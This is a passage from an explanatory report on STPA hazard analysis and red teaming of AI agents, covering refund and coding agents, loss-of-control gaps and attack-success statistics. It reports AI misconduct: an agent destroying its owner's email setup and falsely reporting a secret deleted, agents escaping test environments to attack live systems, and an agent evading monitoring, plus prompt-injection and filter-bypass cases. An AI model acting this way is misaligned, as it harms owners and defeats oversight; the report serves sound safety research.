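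| Wrong duration | The limit check ends a hold after 24 hours, before the approver has looked at a false claim | H1 |

Each entry includes the circumstances, because the same command can be harmless at one time and harmful at another. For example, holding a $90 refund does no damage if somebody will look at it within the hour. The analysts also record when a type doesn't apply to a command. The agent can't continue a single payment for too long, for instance, because the payment happens at once.

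### How it could come about

In the fourth step, the analysts work out loss scenarios. Suppose the approver approves a $600 refund for a laptop that the customer never sent back. Falzone and Treynor divide the possible explanations according to where in the control loop the problem lies, and the analysts can use the same division here:

1. The approver makes a bad decision. The agent's summary mentions that the warehouse has no record of the laptop, but the approver has seen 300 requests that day and approves this one out of habit.
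2. The approver gets bad information. The customer claimed to have returned the laptop, and the agent's summary repeats this as a fact.

Refunds can also go wrong after a good decision, so the analysts consider two more possibilities:

3. The decision doesn't get through. The approver rejects the refund, but the message goes astray and the hold runs out.
4. The payment system mishandles the decision. It cancels the refund, then treats the agent's second attempt as a new request and pays it.

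In the case of the bad summary, no component has broken. Some customers lie, the agent summarises what they write, and the approver reads the summary. A model that is harder to fool would help, but the shop could also let the approver see the warehouse's records directly, which would help no matter which model the shop uses.

The approver's habit is harder to deal with. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many confirmation requests tire of them and stop paying attention. The shop could make this worse by asking the approver to check more refunds, even though that seems cautious.

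Google had a significant outage in 2021 with causes much like these. Google has a program that reduces a service's quota, the computing resources set aside for it, if the service isn't using all of them. The program received a figure for one important service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The designers had foreseen that a reduction might be wrong, so the program waited several weeks before applying it, to give people time to step in. But nobody received notice of the pending change, and the outage followed when the program applied the new quota.

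The program had responded to the false figure exactly as its designers intended. According to Falzone and Treynor, engineers had paid a lot of attention to how it calculated quotas and much less to the information it received, an imbalance the two have also seen in other systems. They explained the outage with hindsight, but they also report that Google has since used STPA to anticipate similar problems before any damage occurred.

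Analysts can use loss scenarios to change the design. Doshi and colleagues propose turning the results into rules that a separate program would enforce on the agent, since the agent might not follow a written instruction. For the calendar agent, the program would always keep private details out of emails to people who shouldn't see them and require a notice to every participant after a change. It would let routine notices through and ask the user only about doubtful cases, so the user would be less likely to tire of requests.

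Doshi and colleagues tested their proposed rules on a mathematical model of the agent, using software that searched every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. This result depends on correct labels, because the rules can't protect an appointment that nobody has marked as private. They also limit their proposal to agents with a specific task.

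### Three AI projects

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three real uses of AI. A Dutch project was developing software to warn doctors when a premature baby was likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A Canadian project was developing software to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes, with no human approving each dose. In the third case, artists used image generators to make storyboards for videos.

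The losses varied widely. For the sepsis warning, they included a baby's death, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of medical privacy. For the storyboards, they included a loss of creativity and diversity. The researchers concluded that no standard list of losses would suit every AI system, and recommended using existing lists of harms and consulting the people affected.

Each of the three cases had three control diagrams, covering different stages from data collection to everyday use. One of the unsafe control actions for the sepsis project was the choice of input data. The software is supposed to raise the alarm before a doctor suspects sepsis, but the team could choose data that already reflect a doctor's suspicions. The model might then look accurate in tests but be of little use on the ward. Drawing another diagram raised the question of whether doctors have to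 act on the alarm. If the hospital requires it, the software partly controls the doctor. That is a decision about hospital policy, and it would not come up in any test of the model's accuracy.

Some unsafe control actions came from faulty software or equipment, some from poor design decisions or misuse, and others from poor communication between teams. The researchers often found that a model's developers had no way to report problems to the people who had collected its data. In the storyboard case, a responsible-AI analyst might not have time to review the data before the product's launch, so the launch date could lead to an unsafe filter as easily as a programming error could.

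Rismani and colleagues concluded from their own analyses that STPA needed only a few changes for AI, and they wrote a guide for people with no training in safety engineering. They didn't compare STPA with another method on the same systems, so the study shows that STPA can produce sensible findings about AI but can't show how many hazards it missed.

The effort varied by case. For the sepsis warning, the lead author had one preliminary meeting with a developer and relied mainly on a published paper. The insulin analysis took monthly meetings with two researchers, and the storyboard analysis took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The study, including the guide, ran from September 2022 to December 2023. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes expertise and time, that its results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and that commands and feedback are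 a crude way to describe how people work together.

None of the three systems was an AI agent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to an AI agent and found that it can identify causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

The widest of these analyses, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), covers an AI company that uses its own models as agents to write code for its internal systems. It examines how the company might lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

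The company is a generic one that the researchers put together from AI developers' public documents, laws and research. They assumed that it already takes reasonable precautions. It logs what the agents do, monitors them automatically, restricts where some of them can run, and normally has a person review their code before accepting it. The researchers then used STPA and two related methods to look for the risks that would remain.

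#### Missing responsibilities

In System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts examine an early description of how an organisation plans to run a system. They check whether the description assigns each task to someone, specifies the feedback that person needs, and explains how different controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish this description in one document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, other company reports and regulations. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

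Four tasks had no named owner:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The risk assessments and quarterly summaries correspond to legal obligations in California, so outsiders could reasonably expect to find out who is responsible for them.

The documents contained much more about the technical controls, such as limits on which files an agent can open and which commands it can run. But they didn't make clear who writes the rules these controls enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a series of changes that each loosen the rules a little may all look acceptable. Nobody is responsible for checking how much the rules have loosened overall.

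The documents also named someone who could expand a model's use, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. This gap may cause no harm until there is an emergency, when staff might lose time working out who can order a restriction.

Carlucci and colleagues note that these are gaps in public documents. A company may have assigned every one of these tasks to someone without publishing this. Regulators and other outsiders can therefore use the findings to decide what to ask, and a company could answer many of the questions quickly.

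#### Interventions that come too late

For the STPA, the researchers drew three controllers: the team that oversees safety and security, the software engineers, and the agent. One of their eight hazards was that the company's safeguards no longer match what the model can do. They then found that the oversight team's command to stop an agent could come after the agent had done the damage.

One possible cause is that the warning reaches the team late or not at all. Another is that the team sees the need to act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. A 30-minute delay in monitoring was already a concern in the STECA. If a manager needs another 20 minutes to get permission to stop the agent, and the agent makes one change a minute, it will have made 50 more changes by then. Testing the stop command on its own would show that it works, but would not reveal these delays.

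#### Controls that wear down

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for problems that develop while everyone is doing their job normally. The analysts list an organisation's main activities and record what each one requires, what it produces, what regulates it and how timing affects it. People and machines carry out these activities slightly differently each time, so the analysts ask what could happen if several vary at once while each stays within acceptable limits.

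Carlucci and colleagues described six activities, from setting policy to reviewing code, and found four ways in which the company's controls could weaken:

1. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the review process the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster and they all weaken the controls.
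2. The company upgrades the model. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old model.
3. The agent's code, tests and documentation build up until they become the standard by which people judge its later work. If the agent has a bias, the tests may come to share it.
4. Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code. They tend to check that the code fits the explanation, when they should be judging the code independently.

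The last problem is much like that of the refund agent's summaries. Giving the reviewer more time might not solve it, since even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account. The monitoring may not help either, because it runs after the session ends, when the reviewer may already have accepted the code.

#### How far to trust the findings

The three methods revealed different things about the same weakness. The STECA showed that the public documents name nobody to keep certain policies up to date, and the FRAM suggested what might happen over time if nobody does. The researchers recommend starting with STECA, then using STPA and then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel and haven't tested this order.

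Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents. This matters most for FRAM, which is meant for studying how people really work, because the documents only show how companies describe that work. They have no evidence that reviewers at any AI company have become less careful or that exceptions have accumulated. A company could check for both in its own records, for example by counting its current exceptions and measuring the time between an alert and a response.

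The results also depend on the analysts, since another team could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for such methods, which make the analysts' judgements visible so that others can challenge them. They dropped two of their FRAM findings, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software-quality problem. They didn't rank the rest, since they had no data on how often such things happen.

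Another limit of FRAM, particularly important for AI, is that it assumes people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitoring would break that assumption, so the four findings don't show how well the company's controls would work against such an agent.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone wouldn't have produced their findings. That's very likely true of a missing job description. It's less clear for a late intervention, because a realistic emergency drill might also reveal one and they didn't run a comparison.

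Larger deployments may be harder to analyse. Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes of lost control, but based them on a simple loop between one controller and one process. The prompts do not cover systems with several AI agents, systems that change their own training, or systems in which nobody is clearly in charge.

### What the analysis costs

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types for every command. With four kinds of loss scenario for each action, analysts would have 320 scenarios to write and keep up to date. Even the five commands in the refund agent's table could lead to 20 unsafe control actions and 80 scenarios.

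Mylius reports that in an early trial of STPA at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Falzone and Treynor report that by the end of 2024 an analysis took engineer-weeks, and that Google had found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus were still teaching the method in March 2026 (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026), and by then Klein had used it on dozens of Google's internal systems.

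These figures suggest that a large software company has the resources to use STPA. But they come from people who use and promote the method, and they don't include how many of the scenarios engineers already knew about or how many were false alarms. In Google SRE's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two Google engineers also say they are adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software.

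Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that, in all the comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario those methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They helped create STPA, and for evidence they cite presentations at workshops on the method. Koessler and Schuett, as outsiders, thought it took a long time to learn and apply. Both could be right, because an experienced team might work quickly while a company's first analysis takes months. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) acknowledges that beginners can get stuck on loss scenarios and offers a more formal way to construct them, which also helps reviewers find gaps.

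### Language models as hazard analysts

Much of the work in the third and fourth steps is going through combinations, so several groups have tried giving it to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues left the losses, hazards and control diagram to people. They gave these to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the handbook's example of an aircraft's braking system, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers who knew STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the output was correct.

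The near-perfect score for scenarios is less impressive than it looks, because the list of hazards included some from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. One was about a satellite that couldn't collect scientific data because of a communication error. The reviewers marked it as correct and useful, although it has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also point out that the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

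A score like this also leaves out what the model missed. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) comes closer to measuring these omissions. It reports that several models reached a recall of about 92% on STPA tasks, where recall is the share of items in the reference answers that a model found. No structured set of STPA results existed before, so the researchers had to make their own reference answers, which may omit some of a system's real hazards.

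A hazard analysis tool can itself cause harm if engineers trust a bad analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran STPA on their own language-model tool for STPA. They found that it might cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, keep no record of how it reached a result, or email a report that still contains errors. Someone could also tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis. The team wrote 21 rules for the tool's answers and eight for the software around the model, such as keeping a log of every request.

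To test the rules for answers, the researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke failures such as invented citations. The tool's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.03 without the rules to 1.85 with them. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers designed the scoring themselves, but the gap is large enough to suggest that specific instructions are worth writing.

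The researchers also had the tool analyse itself to see whether it would arrive at the eight rules for its software. A pair of stronger models covered all eight, and a weaker pair covered three. This is weak evidence that the models discovered anything, since their instructions already contained the rules. In an earlier test, stricter rules seemed to make the tool find more of its own hazards, but the researchers reported that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test under more controlled conditions.

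Their comparison of five models is more useful to a company choosing a tool. On three ordinary systems, including a car's emergency brake and a medical pump, the least thorough model listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and the most thorough listed 183. The software made every model consider all four types of unsafe control action for every command. But the models drew the control structures themselves, and a model that draws fewer controllers or commands has fewer combinations to consider.

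A longer list isn't necessarily better, because it may contain repetition and trivial cases. Tetteh and colleagues had no analyses by human experts for comparison, so they can't say whether a list of 183 is thorough or inflated by such entries, or what all five models missed. They call the tool an aid to expert review, not a replacement for it. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a company would still need to compare their results with expert analyses to know how far to rely on them.

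Carlucci and colleagues similarly used one language model to suggest loss scenarios for their STPA and another to sort the scenarios into groups. They warn that using the models may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and treat the results as candidates for people to check.

Experts who share the work with a model should probably spend most of their time on the control structure. If the refund agent's diagram left out the approver's power to reject a refund, the analysis would lose up to four unsafe control actions and sixteen scenarios. A model could fill in every remaining combination correctly, and the table would look complete despite the omission.

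## What does red teaming find, and what shapes its results?

A hazard analysis of the refund agent identifies failures that might happen. In the HAZOP, for example, one possible failure was that the agent might pay twice for one order when the payment system is slow. The shop's staff can't tell from the table whether this would happen, because the payment system may detect and ignore a repeated request. They could find out in an afternoon by slowing down a test copy of the payment system and asking the agent for a refund. A double payment would give them a demonstration that is hard to dismiss. If the agent pays only once, they can work on something else, at least until the next software update.

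Tests can also reveal behaviour that isn't in anybody's table.

### Surprises and false alarms

In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked another person's AI agent to keep a secret, to see whether it would tell its owner. The researcher then pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed a drastic alternative, got the researcher's approval, and wiped its own email set-up. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website and had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

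The researcher was looking for a leak but found that the agent had damaged its owner's property to prevent one. A HAZOP team might have thought of something similar by applying the guide word "more" to "delete an email", but it would also have had to know that the delete tool was missing and guess what the agent would do without it. In another case, an agent refused a stranger's direct request for a social security number, then disclosed it when the stranger asked for the whole email. An analyst who knew only about the refusal might have recorded that the agent protects private data.

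Testing can also produce much larger surprises. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environments and onto the internet, where about 700 of them took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that no human had directed this. Testing a capable system can therefore cause real damage, a risk that analysis on paper doesn't carry.

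Testers sometimes fail to find a weakness they suspected. *Agents of Chaos* documents attempts to get agents to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails and pass malicious messages to other agents, all of which the agents refused. The researchers warn that "a failed attempt doesn't mean it can't happen". Several of them had tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

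An agent can also pass a test for a bad reason. Two agents rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they had checked the claim by asking one of the accounts the impostor supposedly controlled. If someone really had stolen the account, the agents would probably have trusted the thief.

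One counterexample is enough to show that a weakness exists, so the twenty people in *Agents of Chaos* could learn a lot in two weeks. The study does not try to estimate how often agents fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, but adds that failures among multiple agents often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

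### How the instructions change the result

What testers find depends partly on what somebody asked them to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. They found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies the risk, how long it is, whether it includes examples, and whether it defines harm. The rest concern the exercise:

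- the testers' expertise, roles and incentives
- the system they attack and the rules they must follow
- their time or budget, and whether they work at the same time
- how they report results and how somebody judges success

Red-teaming instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and exercises lasted from half an hour to two weeks. Two teams could test the same system for the same kind of harm under almost entirely different instructions.

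To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers ran a simulation in which only the instructions changed. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets in total. The broadest level named only the kind of harm. The middle level added a subcategory, such as loss of life, and the most specific also gave one particular way of causing it.

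The researchers gave every set to the same attacking model, which wrote 100 prompts for each and refined them by a fixed procedure. They aimed these at five target models, making 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model graded the answers, and counted an attack as successful if the target gave usable help with the harmful request. The success rates were:

| Kind of harm | Broad description | Middle level | Most specific |
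|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the broadest and the most specific descriptions both led to more successes than those in between. But only psychological harm improved at the specific end. For physical harm and autonomy, more detail meant fewer successes. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with a broad description to about 5% with either of the more detailed ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe physical harm triggers the model's refusals, while a broad request can avoid them. For autonomy, they suggest that a narrower target leaves the attacker with fewer productive directions to search. Whether detail helps therefore seems to depend on which harm the instructions name and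 how well the target model guards against it.

The length of the instructions was the strongest predictor of success. Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time and long ones 19.2%, compared with 14.9% for those in between. Instructions with examples succeeded more often than those without (21.7% vs. 14.4%), but instructions that explicitly defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% vs. 18.7%).

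The evidence is weaker for examples and definitions than for detail. The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, but whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five templates they came from. Templates with examples may differ from the others in ways that matter more than the examples do, and five templates are too few to rule this out. The effect of definitions was also the least certain statistically.

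Feffer and colleagues found that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. The main patterns also held when the researchers used a leading company's model as the attacker and when they used it as a target.

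Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red team's coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". If a team reports few harms of some kind, its instructions may be as much the reason as the model is. The researchers want red teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions when the exact text would help attackers. Many published exercises don't describe their instructions at all.

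### Hazards as a briefing

A hazard analysis produces text much like these instructions. The first hazard in the refund agent's STPA was that the shop has paid a refund it doesn't owe. If the shop briefs its testers with this and the other two hazards, they'll probably work hard at extracting false refunds. They may not notice that the agent promises customers a discount that doesn't exist, or gives them wrong legal advice about faulty goods.

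Definitions may also make testers worse at finding even the harms on the list. In Feffer and colleagues' figures, the success rate was about a fifth lower with definitions and about 50% higher with examples. An STPA also produces loss scenarios, such as one in which the agent repeats a customer's false claim about a laptop to the approver as fact, and these are closer to examples than to definitions. This might suggest that the shop should give its testers the scenarios but not the hazards.

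That goes further than the evidence, mainly because the testers in the simulation were language models. The researchers suggest that a formal definition lowers success because it may trigger a safety refusal. A human tester won't refuse to continue after reading a definition of fraud, but might treat the list as complete and stop once every item is ticked. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't replace research with human testers.

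The study also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many distinct new hazards they revealed. Suppose two teams each make 100 attempts on the refund agent. One works from a list and gets 20 false refunds, all through the same weakness. The other has no list and gets ten, but through five different weaknesses. The shop learns far more from the second team, despite its lower success rate. The simulation doesn't show whether a list of defined hazards raises or lowers the number of distinct hazards a team finds, which matters most for combining the two methods.

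Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. One of them said that a well-known collection lists more than 100 harmful actions, but that most entries reword the same actions.

The interviews also show that people who reused a collection took over its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. Among those who gathered new conversations between people and models, one set 22 categories in advance, while another read the conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see a trade-off between these approaches. Categories chosen in advance fit the aims of the research but may miss unexpected harms. Categories drawn from the conversations can include those harms, but they depend more on the sorter's judgement.

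### What a clean result is worth

A red team that finds nothing may have tested a safe system, or may have been unlucky. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. If the testers send 300 such requests, the chance that they see no failures is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Over a million such requests, the shop would make about 1,000 wrong payments. The real chance of missing the flaw may be higher, because this calculation assumes that the testers send the right kind of request. If fraudsters use a trick that no tester thought of, the 300 clean results are no evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues note that bugs often evade detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

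Positive results can be hard to interpret too. Some of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were unsure how to count a technique that worked in one run and failed in the next. They were also conflicted about what counts as harm. For example, a model asked how to make a bomb may give made-up instructions. It should have refused, but nobody could build anything from the answer.

These uncertainties matter most when somebody turns the results into a number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often can't support the comparisons people make with them. In one study they examined, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The new method got 392 answers to each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the older method got a single answer. If a request works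 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 attempts is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

A nearly useless attack can therefore appear almost unstoppable. The new method may still have been better, but those two percentages don't show it.

Grading errors can mislead in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, and a grader that is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the grader tends to raise false alarms about one system and miss failures in the other, their measured failure rates can be 60% and 46%. The test questions may also be a poor guide to harm. The researchers looked at ten supposedly harmful questions about politics from a published evaluation and judged that only one would clearly lead a model to break OpenAI's policy if it answered.

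Chouldechova and colleagues limit this criticism to measurement. Red teaming can also provide an "existence proof", an example showing that something is possible, which doesn't require a rate. If one tester gets $190 for a parcel that nobody returned, the shop has a reason to look for the cause whether the trick works once in ten attempts or once in 500. An existence proof is less useful to a developer that wants to show its new model is safer than its old one. For such comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a threat model that specifies in advance which attacks matter, what the attacker can do and what counts as success.

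Majumdar and colleagues report a lack of consensus about what AI red teaming should cover, how to organise it and how to assess it. They also report a resulting worry that companies may sometimes do it for show.

### Borrowing from computer security

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams could avoid several of these problems by adopting the habits of security red teams. Its main criticism is that AI testers often attack only the model and ignore the software around it, even when that software is easier to attack. It also repeats the criticism that researchers who study how to make chatbots break their rules seldom check whether a criminal could get the same information from a web search.

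One review covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, but none reported preparing the exercise with the system's owner, scanning the system for weak points or exploiting its ordinary software. The security papers covered the stages of an exercise better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

Security red teams use threat modelling to decide what to test. In Sinha and colleagues' account, the work goes roughly like this:

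1. The team describes a particular kind of attacker, including the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods. It bases this on reports of real attacks and on the system's own records.
2. It looks for the routes that this attacker could take through the whole system, and gives priority to those that are both likely and damaging.
3. It agrees rules of engagement with the system's owner, which settle the scope, the limits, the testers' legal protection and who will hear about the findings.
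4. It carries out the attack as that attacker would, which security specialists call adversary emulation.

The refund agent's most likely attacker is a petty fraudster who wants money quickly and has a few stolen customer accounts. The fraudster may find it easier to change a customer's bank details through the shop's password-reset page and wait for a legitimate refund than to fool the agent. A team that tested only the agent's replies would miss this attack.

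The agreement about who is told about the findings also matters. Researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness, and Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

People who oppose the merger argue that AI differs in kind from ordinary software, so security methods would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues agree that models fail in ways that are hard to predict or explain, and that many of their weaknesses have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. But attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through the AI, and a system can be vulnerable even if each of its parts is secure. STPA likewise treats safety as a property of the whole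 system.

This reply is strong where there is an attacker, but weaker where there isn't one. Nobody wanted the calendar agent in Doshi and colleagues' example to tell a user's colleagues about a medical appointment, so no attacker profile would have led a tester to that failure. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a badly aligned AI could itself be treated somewhat like a disloyal employee. That extends the method a little, but it still doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, which hazard analysis is better suited to finding.

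Their advice to make the threat model as specific as possible and keep closely to it also conflicts with the simulation. Feffer, Sinha and Heidari worked on both papers, and in the later one, more specific instructions often led to fewer successes. The advice may still be right for a team with two weeks to find out what real criminals are likely to do, but a team that sticks closely to one attacker's profile has little chance of finding a hazard that nobody has named. Sinha and colleagues do allow for speculative threat models, to discover new kinds of attack.

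AI companies probably neglect threat modelling less than they used to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that they now use it widely to identify risks, commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. These risks mostly concern what a model could help somebody do, so a company can have a detailed threat model for them and still not test the password-reset page.

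### Who decides what to test

The people who set a red team's limits may have reasons to keep them narrow. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Many described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and in some cases just before release. By then, a finding about the basic design could require expensive changes and delay the launch.

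One tester's team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data, exploiting a flaw that the defenders, or blue team, could not fix. Managers eventually ordered the team to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. Another tester recalled that on the fifth day of testing, a boss hinted that the red team should lose to avoid trouble later.

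Checklists also limited the testing. At a social media company, four testers each monitored a different set of keywords in AI-written comments, and their discussions didn't go beyond those keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A team could work through such a list without learning whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

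Regulation can encourage companies to look only for the harms that regulators list. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would settle for second least, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. The company would have little reason to look for other harms.

Even without pressure from managers, testers may narrow the search themselves. One interviewee said that in-house testers know how their colleagues trained the model, so they look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Another had instructions to skip any attack already described online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed it. Testers also seldom used research on the people who would use the system. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, testers gave vague answers that varied from teenagers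 to "only consumers".

Low status makes it harder for red teamers to push back. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Ren and colleagues can't show how common any of this is. They recruited some participants through other participants, more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience, and several worked at universities. The long keyword lists may reflect Chinese regulation more than red teaming in general. But software companies everywhere face launch dates and costly late changes, so similar pressures probably exist elsewhere.

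Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper. They also recommend studying both vulnerable and malicious users to decide what to test. A hazard analysis could help with the timing because the shop can do one before it has an agent to attack. A manager could still cancel a test, but if the hazard is already in the shop's risk register, somebody has to record that it remains untested or leave a gap that an auditor can see.

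## How does a hazard analysis become red-team tests, and how do findings flow back?

Testers can't test a hazard directly, because it describes a result but not how to cause it. The first hazard in the refund agent's STPA, for example, is that the shop has paid a refund it doesn't owe. To turn this into a test, someone has to pick an unsafe control action, decide who might cause it and how, and define in advance what counts as a failure. A tester could pose as a customer who has kept a $380 coffee machine, claim to have sent it back, and ask the agent to pay the refund in two parts. The shop's controls have failed if both payments go out and no human sees them.

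Microsoft's AI red team works in a similar way without a formal hazard analysis. The team starts from the harm a product could do where people use it, then works backward to the ways somebody could cause that harm (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). It describes each case by the system, the person involved, the steps that person takes, the weakness that makes the steps work, and the impact. In one example, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise emails, and the assistant shows its user a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often can't tell their developer's instructions from text they are only supposed to read. The impact could be stolen data or a malware infection.

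A test can also simulate an ordinary user instead of an attacker. Microsoft's testers have played people in distress who turn to a chatbot, and have asked an image generator 50 times for a secretary and a boss to see which genders it drew. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works hard to extract it.

A hazard analysis can help testers decide what counts as harm. Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, wants red teams to test against a particular product's safety requirements, because an answer that is dangerous from a medical adviser may be acceptable from a writing tool. In an STPA, analysts produce such requirements by restating the hazards as constraints. If the constraint is that the shop must not pay refunds it doesn't owe, two testers are unlikely to disagree about whether the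 coffee machine case counts as harm.

### Four ways to combine them

The simplest arrangement is to do the hazard analysis first and give the testers the results. Each test then has a reason, the shop can test for the worst hazards first, and staff can write the tests before the agent exists.

But the testers also inherit the analysts' blind spots. If the analysts left the password-reset page out of their diagram, it won't be in their table either, and testers who work through every row will never open that page. This is worse than an ordinary gap because a second team seems to have confirmed the analysis when it has only repeated the analysts' assumptions.

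A looser briefing reduces the problem. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with open questions, such as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" These questions give testers more room than a list of unsafe control actions does, and testers can help shape them.

Red teaming can also come first. Testers explore the system without a list, and analysts then work out the causes of what the testers found. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found that "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden content, got past the defences against sexual images. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. An analyst could then look for other places where the system checks words when the harm is in the image.

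If red teaming comes before hazard analysis, the assessment can't start until there is a working system. Analysts may then explain only the red team's findings and not look for other hazards, particularly if one finding is dramatic. The version tested also matters. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing an early model without safeguards can reveal its underlying abilities, but that the results may be out of date once developers add the safeguards. Analysts who build on early findings therefore have to check them again.

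Two teams can also work in parallel, one from the description and the other on the running agent, and compare their lists of problems at the end. Neither team influences the other, so each list helps show what the other team missed. But the shop pays for two full exercises, and its analysts may spend days on a failure that a tester could have ruled out in an afternoon. Comparing the lists also takes judgement, since "the agent pays twice" and "duplicate transaction after a timeout" may be the same problem. The teams may be less independent than they seem if one manager briefed both.

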